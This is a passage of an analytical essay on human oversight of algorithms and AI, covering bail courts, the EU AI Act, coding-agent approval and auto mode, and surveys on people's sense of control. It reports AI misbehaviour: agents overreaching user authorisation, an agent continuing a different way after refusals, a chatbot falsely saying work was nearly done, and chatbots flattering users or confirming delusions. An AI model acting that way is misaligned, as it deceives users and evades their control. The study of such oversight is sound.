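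One of her cases is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control. The pilots made serious mistakes, but automation had also left them with little practice for that situation and then returned control to them just as it arose.

Elish argues that people take the blame for a machine's failures, while Albright finds that a machine's advice can protect people from blame. These seem to conflict, but both can happen in the same workplace. A judge can point to the algorithm's advice if a released defendant commits a routine offence, but if a disaster leads to a public inquiry, the investigators will ask who signed the decision and whether that person could have stopped it.

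In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and argues that they fail to prevent errors. He also argues that, by promising that a person will catch mistakes, they make it easier for governments to adopt algorithms that would otherwise look unacceptable. Green would require an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

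Defenders of oversight can reply that removing people from these decisions would often be worse. In Allegheny County, a fully automatic system would have acted on every incorrect zero in the database. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that such faults are always a risk, so agencies should design their systems to help people find and correct mistakes. The bail study compares people with an algorithm that works perfectly, so it leaves out the benefit of having people catch these faults.

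The bail study also partly supports defenders of human overrides, because a few judges improved on the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy is right for everyone. A court could give its most skilled judges more discretion, train others to focus on relevant information, and limit the discretion of the rest. Researchers at HIIG, a German research institute, call human judgment indispensable in ambiguous lending cases.

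Responsibility can also make people more careful. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which holding people accountable reduced automation bias. But accountability can instead make people defer to the algorithm, as it did with the judges facing re-election. The effect probably depends on whether people are evaluated on how well they decided or on whether they can defend themselves after a bad outcome.

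These replies are good arguments against removing people from decisions, but they don't refute Green, who asks for evidence that oversight works in a particular setting. The hotline and the bail court show why that evidence is necessary. Professionals in both had extra information and the power to disagree with the algorithm, but the hotline staff limited its errors while most of the judges added to them.

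### What Article 14 requires, and when

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that score people's creditworthiness or select job applicants. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and decide not to use it, as well as override an output or stop the system. Oversight measures should be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

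Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, especially when a system gives recommendations. This is sensible but probably not enough. Sánchez's review includes a trial in which wrong AI advice misled doctors trained in AI literacy.

The article also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. If a bank gave its officers a working override button, a training course and four minutes per file, it might be hard to prove that the oversight was inadequate. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* accepts that people sometimes correct algorithms but argues that the law should require tests of whether they do. It reports an experiment in which people did not learn over several rounds to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

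These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law has postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Organisations can use the delay to test their overseers, but Article 14 does not require them to publish how many errors those overseers miss.

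### The right to contest a decision

The professional decides whether to override the algorithm, and the person whose loan, job or freedom is at stake can't make her do it. That person may have a right to contest the decision, but this works quite differently from an override.

The loan officer sees the score and can override a recommendation in either direction before the decision takes effect. The applicant will contest only a decision that hurts him, usually after a refusal, and he may not know that a model was involved. If the officer does nothing, the recommendation stands, and the applicant has to find the time, the knowledge and perhaps the legal help to challenge it.

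The right to contest a decision under European data protection law mainly covers solely automated decisions, so a bank might try to avoid it by having an officer approve every score. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend. If an officer always agrees with the model, the decision may therefore still count as automated, even though she has the power to refuse.

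The AI Act separately gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An explanation can help them find grounds for a challenge, but it doesn't change the outcome by itself.

A right to be heard may also come too late to have much effect. In the bail court, defendants appeared by video link from jail at hearings that generally lasted less than five minutes, and the judge had usually decided beforehand. A defendant could be formally allowed to speak and still have almost no control over the decision. For a loan applicant, the equivalent of the officer's contingency is how much contesting a refusal raises his chance of getting the loan, which depends on who hears the complaint. An officer reviewing her own decision may just defend it, and another officer may see the same score and agree with it too.

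However, the applicant often knows facts that are available to neither the officer nor the model. He may know, for example, that a debt in his file belongs to someone with the same name, or that he missed three payments while he was in hospital. His complaint can reveal an error that the officer could not have seen. If the bank told officers which of their refusals it later reversed, they would also learn about some of the wrongful refusals that normally stay hidden. They would still not hear from applicants who assumed that complaining would make no difference and so accepted a wrongful refusal.

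## Approving and interrupting AI coding agents

A loan officer might decide thirty loan applications in a day, but a programmer who gives a job to a coding agent may have to answer hundreds of requests for permission, most of them for harmless commands. The programmer can supervise the agent in three ways.

She can answer an approval prompt for each action. She makes the most decisions this way, but she has to predict what each command will do, often in the middle of other work.

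A developer can review a coding agent's plan before the agent starts work, and either accept it or send it back. She makes one larger decision while it is still easy to change course, although the plan may not mention every command the agent later runs.

Instead of answering approval prompts, a developer can let the agent run and interrupt it when it goes wrong. But she has to be watching, and the agent may do something she can't undo before she steps in.

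Most people combine several ways of overseeing coding agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. In the survey, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents, 52% check the result at the end, 51% set limits in advance, and 40% sometimes let an agent run with little monitoring. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users, 11 of whom preferred check-ins at key milestones to constant interruption.

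A user who refuses a command overrides the agent but does not necessarily redirect it. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals, the agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The programmer couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals. Sending back a plan or interrupting with new instructions lets the user explain the objection.

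### More automatic approval and more interruptions

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, published a study of millions of interactions with its products. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for roughly 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of turns to about 9%. (A turn is the work an agent does between one message from the user and the next.)

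Anthropic interprets this as users changing strategy as they gain experience. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users are still supervising, but they focus their attention where it is more useful. A less favorable explanation is that they got used to approving requests and then turned off the approval prompts.

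The rise in interruptions fits both explanations, because someone who no longer gets prompts has no other way to stop the agent midway. Suppose that a new user gets five prompts per turn and refuses 3% of them. She refuses something in about 14% of turns, and she also interrupts in 5%. An experienced user who gets no prompts and interrupts in 9% of turns steps in only about half as often, even though her interruption rate is nearly twice as high. (This assumes that the study did not count refusals as interruptions.)

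Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone.

The experienced users were also unusual. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study's text, gives the automatic-approval figures for people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day, and people who disliked working this way had presumably left. Anthropic points out that Claude Code asked for manual approval by default, so some of the increase may just reflect people changing a setting they never wanted.

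### Complacency or better-placed supervision?

Developers seem to have a habitual level of trust in AI agents and apply it to nearly everything. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who used a range of agents. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave an agent, while differences between activities explained about 2%. For security and compliance work, 39% of autonomy ratings were high, compared with 53% for testing. These results only weakly support the idea that experienced users place their supervision better, keeping close control of risky work and relaxing elsewhere.

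People described themselves differently in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, where 70% said they oversee agents more closely when the work is important or risky, and 77% said they more carefully check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Both surveys may be right. Wu and colleagues compared activities, and an activity such as "testing" can involve a toy project or a hospital's database, so their comparison would not show whether people oversee riskier work more closely.

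Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who approve freely make up for it with other checks. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to examine approval requests less closely, and they did not use more safeguards. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the finished code weren't reliably more careful about the agent's actions. Of this group, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance.

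Still, 57% of the developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. Wu and colleagues propose testing whether these developers read approval requests less closely, as the better-placement explanation predicts. They also accept that it can be reasonable to approve a familiar, low-risk command without studying it.

The best evidence would be the mistakes that people fail to catch. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and counted user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically. We can't use these counts to estimate how risky automatic approval is, because people don't file reports about sessions in which nothing went wrong.

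*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected logs of almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had chosen to publish them. The logs cover eight widely used agents, but the figures on interruptions come only from Claude Code. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users, and objected to the agent's work after about 46% of prompts. They objected about as often when the agent wrote virtually all the code as when they wrote it themselves, which suggests they were still paying attention.

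However, the code that agents wrote almost alone introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for code that people wrote. People complained just as often, but more flaws got through. The projects and the people may have differed, and an automatic scanner counted the flaws. Still, as with the bail judges, the number of interventions is little evidence of their quality.

None of these studies compared how well new and experienced users catch the same mistakes. An experiment could plant identical mistakes in both groups' sessions and count how many each group stopped before any damage was done. If experienced users supervise better, they should catch at least as many as new users, without stopping more of the agent's correct work.

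### Approving prompts and rejecting plans

In August, Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. The company takes the 97% as a sign that many people click without reading. It also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and a user who read every prompt carefully would still approve 97% if 97% of the requests should be approved.

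The 39% figure shows that people don't agree to everything. But one plan contains many decisions, so the figure doesn't show that people read plans 13 times as carefully as prompts. If each step of a 16-step plan has a 3% chance of drawing an objection, users will object to something in about 39% of such plans.

The two questions also require different knowledge. A user responding to a prompt has to judge whether a particular command is safe, which she may not know. When she reviews a plan, she has to judge whether it is what she wants, and she knows that better than anyone. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, estimates that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. An AI model sorted the decisions, so the percentages are rough, but plan review seems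 to ask people for the kind of decision they already make.

It also addresses the most common reason developers step in. Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 65% had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, 51% because it changed more than they had asked, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

People exercise control when they reject an agent's plan. That control is effective if the next plan is better, but Anthropic gives no figures on whether it is.

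### One dangerous command among many

The August announcement also describes a trial in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in an artificial project. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if a tester approved it. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated check, an AI model that decides whether an agent's action may go ahead.

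The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the check blocked 89%. The published counts also show how far people and the check caught the same commands:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, if either could have stopped a command alone. Adding a person to the check would have raised detection by about half a percentage point. The testers did worst on the commands that the check missed, where a second reviewer would have been most useful, and caught only 5% of them.

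Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The laboratory research on complacency would predict this drop. But Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the command appeared, so testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have differed from the rest in other ways.

We have good reasons to be cautious about the size of the gap. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result to justify a change to it. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and some may have thought their job was to finish the task. Each saw only one planted command, so we can't tell whether those who caught it were consistently careful or just happened to be paying attention. All of this could make people look worse than they are on their own projects. But they would have to be more than six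 times as good to match the check, and I doubt that owning the code makes that much difference.

### The missing false alarms

Anthropic does not report what share of harmless commands the testers or the check refused, and the trial's detection rates mean little without those figures.

Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that an earlier version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. Some of those 52 were found because an employee had refused them, so they can't be used to judge whether the check is better than a person.

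A false-alarm rate of 0.4% is low, but most blocks can still be mistakes because dangerous actions are rare. If 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, and the check catches 89% of those and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the others, it will stop about 9 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. Roughly four out of five blocks will then be mistakes. A mistaken block does little harm if the agent finds another way to do the job, as Anthropic says it usually does. It matters more if the user wanted that exact action.

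In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, independent researchers Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured people's false alarms. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's actions in email, document and purchasing tasks. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half about unsafe actions. The volunteers were in four groups that saw different amounts of information.

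| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions refused | Harmless actions refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full history | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Even with the shortest prompt, these volunteers caught more than three times the share of bad requests that Anthropic's testers did. They knew that judging requests was their whole task, half of the requests were bad, and they had only 12 to judge. Anthropic's testers met one bad request among dozens while trying to do something else. A figure like 13.6% therefore depends on the job people are doing.

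Better information helped, although the organised version's advantage over the plain history could be due to chance. Better information also took more time. At 100 prompts a day, an extra 17 seconds on each would add up to almost half an hour, and the study doesn't show whether a programmer would still be reading the information by the hundredth prompt.

Automated review did not beat people in every experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Roughly 40% of these overreaching actions went ahead when people had to approve each action, 46% when a model reviewed them, and 60% when people set standing rules in advance. Standing rules were clearly worse than either alternative,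 but the difference between the other two could be due to chance.

The standing rules failed because people often said yes when the agent asked for approval. Each rule could allow a type of action, require the agent to ask first, or forbid it, and people chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, people had personally approved 133.

### Automated review by default

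On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In October it announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps on those plans. An automated check now decides whether to allow risky actions that would once have prompted the user for approval. If it blocks one, Claude tries a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the approval prompts return.

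Whether this switch makes users safer depends on what they did before. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off, so those users gain a check they didn't have. People who clicked yes to everything are probably safer too. Users who read each command may be less safe, and Anthropic called the switch "arguably a regression" for them in its earlier post. In its August announcement, it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

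Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the trial because users chose their own mode and flagged sessions are not typical.

The approval prompt was an effective control, since a command that the user refused did not run. People seldom refused. The new default removes those decisions from everyone who doesn't ask for them back, but users keep several powers:

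- They can return to approving each action, for one session or as their default.
- They can write rules about what the agent may and may not do, although auto mode ignores their broadest permissions.
- They can still interrupt the agent, and review or discard its code afterwards.

Users lose some power to approve actions in auto mode. The check is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending private code to an outside service, so a user who wants to allow one of them has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Her employer can also set the default for all its staff or turn auto mode off.

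These powers are less useful to people who don't know about them. Many users will presumably keep the default setting, as people tended to keep the starting weights for AI advice, so Anthropic decides for them which actions they see. Anthropic has safety reasons to want fewer prompts, but it also has commercial ones. It reports that team and enterprise customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes.

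The check mainly screens for dangerous actions, so it will let through a harmless change that the user did not want, such as an overcomplicated solution. Developers step in most often to correct unwanted changes, and they still have to do this by reviewing plans or interrupting the agent. Users who no longer answer a hundred prompts a day have more attention for this work, but nobody has measured whether they use it that way. None of these studies measured users' sense of agency either, so we don't know whether users feel more or less in control in auto mode.

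Letting an agent run also makes it more important to find out later what it did. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers grant more autonomy, 35% of the answers mentioned seeing what the agent does and why, and 19% mentioned being able to limit or undo the damage from mistakes. Yet only 20% of the developers logged or audited their agents' actions. The rest could inspect the finished code, but it might not show which files the agent had read or what messages it had sent.

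## Surveys, interviews and conversation records

A programmer can check a coding agent's settings to see what control she has over it. People's control over all the AI in their lives, some of which they never chose to use, is harder to determine, so pollsters have asked people how much control they think they have.

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam et al., 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 US adults, conducted in June 2025. Of those surveyed, 57% thought they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, 30% thought they had some, and 13% thought they had a great deal or quite a bit. When asked about control over how AI is used in their lives, 61% wanted more, 17% were comfortable with the amount they had, and 21% were not sure.

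An override gives a person some control over how she uses an AI system, but not over whether a bank uses AI to score her loan application or a shop answers her calls with a chatbot. So someone who can correct every word ChatGPT writes for her could still reasonably tell Pew that she has no control over whether AI is used in her life.

| Age | Little or no control over whether AI is used | Want more control over how it is used | Comfortable with their control | Not sure |
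|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 42% | 59% | 29% | 12% |
| 30–49 | 50% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 50–64 | 61% | 66% | 13% | 22% |
| 65 and over | 74% | 59% | 7% | 32% |

Groups that used AI more did not always feel more in control. Younger people used AI more and were much more likely to think they had control, though they were about as likely as the oldest group to want more of it. But people with postgraduate degrees also used AI more than people with no more than a high school diploma (46% compared with 20% interacted with it several times a day), and more of them thought they had little or no control (62% compared with 54%). Perhaps people with postgraduate degrees know of more places where companies use AI without asking them.

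Refusing to use AI doesn't seem to make people feel in control either. *Americans and AI 2026*, a later Pew report (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that roughly three-quarters of Americans aged 65 and over never use a chatbot. These non-users have presumably exercised some control over whether AI is used in their lives, but their age group was the most likely to say it had little or none.

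The share of Americans who want more control rose from 55% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. The share who were unsure fell by five points, so much of the rise may come from people who had made up their minds. Pew has published only some of the questions from its February 2026 survey, and neither question about control is among them, so the published results can't show whether people came to feel more in control as chatbots spread.

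None of this measures helplessness. People who say they want more control still care about it, and the two questions don't cover whether anyone had tried to switch off an AI feature or what happened if they did.

### Control that somebody else exercises

A person has personal control over AI if her own actions change what it does to her or for her. A society has collective control if its members can decide together, through laws and other institutions, how companies develop and use AI. Polls about keeping AI "under human control" usually concern collective control.

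*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports on an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation. About 8 in 10 US adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Respondents could easily have called every goal important, but only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

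Many people want the government to exercise this control but doubt that it can. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. If the same people had answered both polls, at least 47% (80 + 67 − 100) would have wanted the government to keep AI under human control while doubting its ability to regulate AI.

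Confidence in collective control also seems to depend on who is in power. Between 2024 and 2026, a period in which a Republican president replaced a Democratic one, the share of Republicans who lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose by 20 points to 74%. Pessimists about AI are more likely to want more regulation, but some optimists want it too. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 83% of people who expect AI's impact to be very negative think the government has done too little, as do 43% of those who expect it to be very positive.

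"Human control" can also mean that a professional has the final say. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) report in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* that 60% of US adults are uncomfortable with AI being used for healthcare tasks like diagnoses and treatments, while 30% are comfortable. People are generally open to AI doing some medical and administrative work but largely want a human to oversee it. That human would be a doctor or an administrator, so the patient would be in much the same position as the loan applicant.

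### Daily users who feel more capable

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines why people feel in control or powerless, which polls can't explain. The researchers visited 51 people in New York, Singapore and Berlin between April and July 2025. The main participants used a chatbot every day. They recorded short videos about three experiences with AI. The researchers then interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work, often going through their chat histories with them.

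Participants most often reported a stronger sense of agency. Beacock and colleagues use this term for a general feeling of being able to shape one's life, rather than the momentary feeling of causing an event that laboratory studies measure. They sorted the gains into five dimensions.

| Dimension | What people felt better able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Complete particular tasks | Fixing a door after showing the chatbot a photo of it |
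| Cognitive | Think clearly and form opinions | Structuring one's thoughts about philosophy |
| Affective | Understand and manage emotions | Regaining clear judgment when angry |
| Relational | Deal with other people | Preparing for an interview with a particular person |
| Structural | Navigate and shape institutions | Learning enough about autism services to question a son's clinicians |

Participants reported fewer structural gains than other gains, and most of the structural examples were about navigating institutions. The father who learned about autism services said he no longer felt out of control, and he may well have got better care for his son, but he did not change how the services worked. Participants generally did not feel that AI gave them power over the labour market, government or the technology itself. Elsa, an actor and support worker in Berlin, said of AI's effect on society,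 "I can't stop it."

In the terms of Spreitzer's empowerment scale, these people seem to have gained more in competence than in impact. Some did report concrete results, such as higher pay or the dismissal of an abusive manager. These are their own accounts of what AI did for them, and Beacock and colleagues accept that some of the gains may be illusory or may come at the expense of later abilities. A survey of 5,154 US adults in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* gives another reason for caution. Its researchers conclude that using AI appears to raise people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge. (They surveyed people at one time, so confident people may also simply use AI more.)

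People who felt they had gained agency put up with serious errors. Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It assured her several times that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She could override it only by making the presentation herself, which she had to do in one night. She went on using the chatbot, which she credited with helping her leave a religious cult.

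Participants with unpredictable lives or little support from others tended to report the largest gains and to use AI for more sensitive matters. Angela, who had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family, called her chatbot an adviser and a "big sister". Nathan, a teacher in Singapore with a strong circle of friends, used his mainly for administrative work and lesson planning, and treated it as a tool.

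Confidence affected how people handled failure. Lila and Teddy were both free to stop using a chatbot at any point, but Lila found it harder. She kept asking the chatbot to revise her emails, then berated herself for the wasted time, much as people blamed themselves when the settings on a social media feed did not work. Teddy, a salesman, easily switched to another company's chatbot when ChatGPT got stuck.

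Beacock and colleagues chose heavy users to learn about the effects of long use, but only about 24% of US adults used a chatbot daily in early 2026, and 51% did not use one at all. Somebody who tried a chatbot, found it unreliable and gave up would not have qualified as a main participant, which partly explains the finding that errors did not drive people away. The participants all lived in or around three rich cities. Google, which sells a chatbot, paid for the research and employed several of the researchers.

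### Questionnaires about dependence and helplessness

Some surveys ask students how helpless they feel, how dependent they are on AI and how controllable they think it is. Researchers often analyse such answers with a mediation model, which assumes that one thing affects another through a third. Here, dependence on AI might make students feel less in control, which might in turn make them feel helpless.

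Suppose a survey finds these invented correlations: −0.50 between dependence and perceived control, −0.50 between perceived control and helplessness, and 0.40 between dependence and helplessness. The model estimates how strongly dependence predicts perceived control, then how strongly perceived control predicts helplessness among students who are equally dependent. Multiplying the two estimates gives the indirect effect.

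| Assumed order | First link | Second link | Indirect effect | Direct effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence → perceived control → helplessness | −0.50 | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Helplessness → perceived control → dependence | −0.50 | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

A researcher who assumed the first order would report that half of the link between dependence and helplessness runs through lost control. But the reverse order gives identical numbers and is just as plausible. A student who already feels that nothing she does will improve her essays may come to depend on a chatbot. The numbers match because two of the correlations are equal. With other correlations the estimates would differ, but both models would still fit the data perfectly, so we could not use the fit to tell which was right.

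A larger effect would show that the answers are more closely related, but it still would not show which causes which. Something else, such as depression or a bad term, could also cause all three, and a student who fills in the questionnaire in a gloomy mood will give gloomy answers throughout.

Surveying the same students several times could show whether dependence rises before helplessness does. A better test would be an experiment that randomly assigned some students to use a chatbot heavily for a term and others to work without one, then gave everyone a hard but solvable problem and no AI. If the chatbot users gave up sooner, that would be some evidence of learned helplessness, although they might just be out of practice. Agreement with a statement such as "I feel helpless without AI" is much weaker evidence.

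### Conversations in which people hand over their judgment

Conversation records show what people typed at the time, without relying on their memory. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors list Anthropic as their affiliation. Every user could override Claude in the simplest sense, by ignoring the answer, arguing with it or closing the window.

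The researchers looked for what they call situational disempowerment. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into caring less about it, or draft a public comment for her that doesn't reflect her views.

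Under this definition, disempowerment depends on whether a person sees the world accurately, judges by her own values and acts on them, not on how much control she has. A loan applicant who knows what he wants and exactly why the bank refused him is not situationally disempowered, although he can't change the decision. A woman who could overrule her chatbot at any moment is disempowered if it convinces her, wrongly, that her sister hates her. Losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to meet one of these criteria, and deferring to somebody doesn't automatically count.

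A transcript seldom reveals a person's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects. Claude models rated this potential from "none" to "severe" for each conversation. The potential to distort beliefs could be rated severe if, for instance, the chatbot confirmed a delusion. The potential to distort actions was severe if the user handed over many decisions in different parts of her life.

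| What the ratings found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against her own values | 0.018% |
| Any moderate or severe potential, relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Any moderate or severe potential, healthcare and wellness | About 5% |
| Any moderate or severe potential, software development | Under 1% |

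Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer than severe potential to distort beliefs, so each kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The 8% for relationships includes moderate cases, so it doesn't show that severe cases are a hundred times as common there as in conversations overall, but it does show that the risk is concentrated there. Programming made up about 40% of conversations and carried little of the risk, perhaps because users find out when their code fails but may accept a chatbot's verdict on a partner without ever learning whether it was fair.

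In the conversations with a risk of distorted action, users often asked what to say and accepted the chatbot's wording unchanged. Some sent its messages to partners or relatives and later said that they regretted it or that the message had not sounded like them. They could have rejected the drafts. Users rarely pushed back when the chatbot judged right and wrong for them, and only somewhat more often when it told them what to do.

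Users also seemed to like such conversations. In a separate set that users had chosen to rate, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people's short-term preferences may conflict with their long-term empowerment. This would be a problem for developers who train models on such ratings, as OpenAI found when GPT-4o began to flatter its users.

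They offer another reading, that the ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer". People ask doctors, priests and older sisters what to do, and many would be annoyed to be asked about their values in return. A user who knows what she is handing over and would still approve of it later has delegated a decision, and calling her disempowered would be patronising. Buijsman and colleagues' defence of giving up control over some tasks applies here too, with the same exception for control over one's values.

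Regret can only partly distinguish delegation from disempowerment. People who regretted sending a message had evidently not wanted to defer that much. But most of those who had adopted distorted beliefs still believed them, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. They might sincerely say that the chatbot had helped them see the truth. A person's later approval is therefore poor evidence that they were right to defer, at least if the conversation changed the beliefs they use to judge it.

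Transcripts also may not show what users did after a conversation. A user who types "I'll send this" may not send it, and one who sends it and regrets it may never tell the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues therefore treat their figures for actual harm as a likely lower bound. The analysis also counted conversations rather than people. If the severe cases were spread evenly, someone who had a thousand conversations a year would have about a 53% chance of at least one, but if they came from a small number of people in crisis, nearly everyone else would have none.

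The ratings may also be wrong. More than 95% were within one level of a human rating, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rater who called every conversation "mild" would pass it on all but the severe cases. Some conversations flagged for users treating the chatbot as a master actually had users demanding that Claude call them "Master".

Severe dependence in these records can look a lot like helplessness. Some users asked whether to shower or eat first, or said they could not make a decision and just cried. Dependence was correlated with a higher risk of disempowerment, but as with the student surveys, the correlation doesn't establish cause. Someone who can't decide whether to shower or eat first may have been in that state before opening the chatbot, and the chatbot may even have been the most useful help they had that day.

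### Capable with the tool, powerless over its place in society

In Pew's February 2026 survey, 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 31% expected it to affect them personally in a negative way. Among chatbot users, 61% said chatbots helped their productivity and 9% said they hurt it. Adults under 30 were the age group most likely to feel some control over AI in 2025, but in 2026 they were the most pessimistic about its effect on society. Gottfried and colleagues report that 48% of them expected AI to harm society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over.

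These views are consistent because they concern different outcomes. Charmaine, a participant in Singapore, used AI to draft better emails and felt that colleagues respected her more. Her actions made a clear difference to her emails and perhaps to her pay, but almost none to whether her employer would one day automate her job, which was among her worries. She seems to have judged about right how much she could affect each outcome.

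A belief that one person can't change the course of AI is therefore not learned helplessness in itself, but it becomes more like helplessness when people conclude that nobody can. Ron Theusch, a truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed about its poll, said that he could do nothing to control AI and that "It's going to evolve." If a law needs the support of a million voters, one voter will almost never decide whether it passes, but the million together will. People who doubt that they can succeed together may stop trying, as Bandura warned. After OpenAI removed GPT-4o, users who had almost no influence individually got it back by acting together.

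Even personal gains can add to collective powerlessness. If AI helps one employee write better emails, she may get ahead of her colleagues. Once they all use it, none has an advantage, and anyone who stops will fall behind. Each made a sensible choice and can still reject any draft, but together they have made it harder to work without AI. Sharma and colleagues connect their findings to Kulveit and colleagues' broader argument that people will lose influence over the economy and culture as AI takes over the roles that now give them that influence.

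Being able to override a chatbot gives its user no say in any of this. People who don't use chatbots also still encounter AI elsewhere. Pew found that 60% of US adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results and 51% do not use chatbots, so at least 11% read the summaries without using chatbots.

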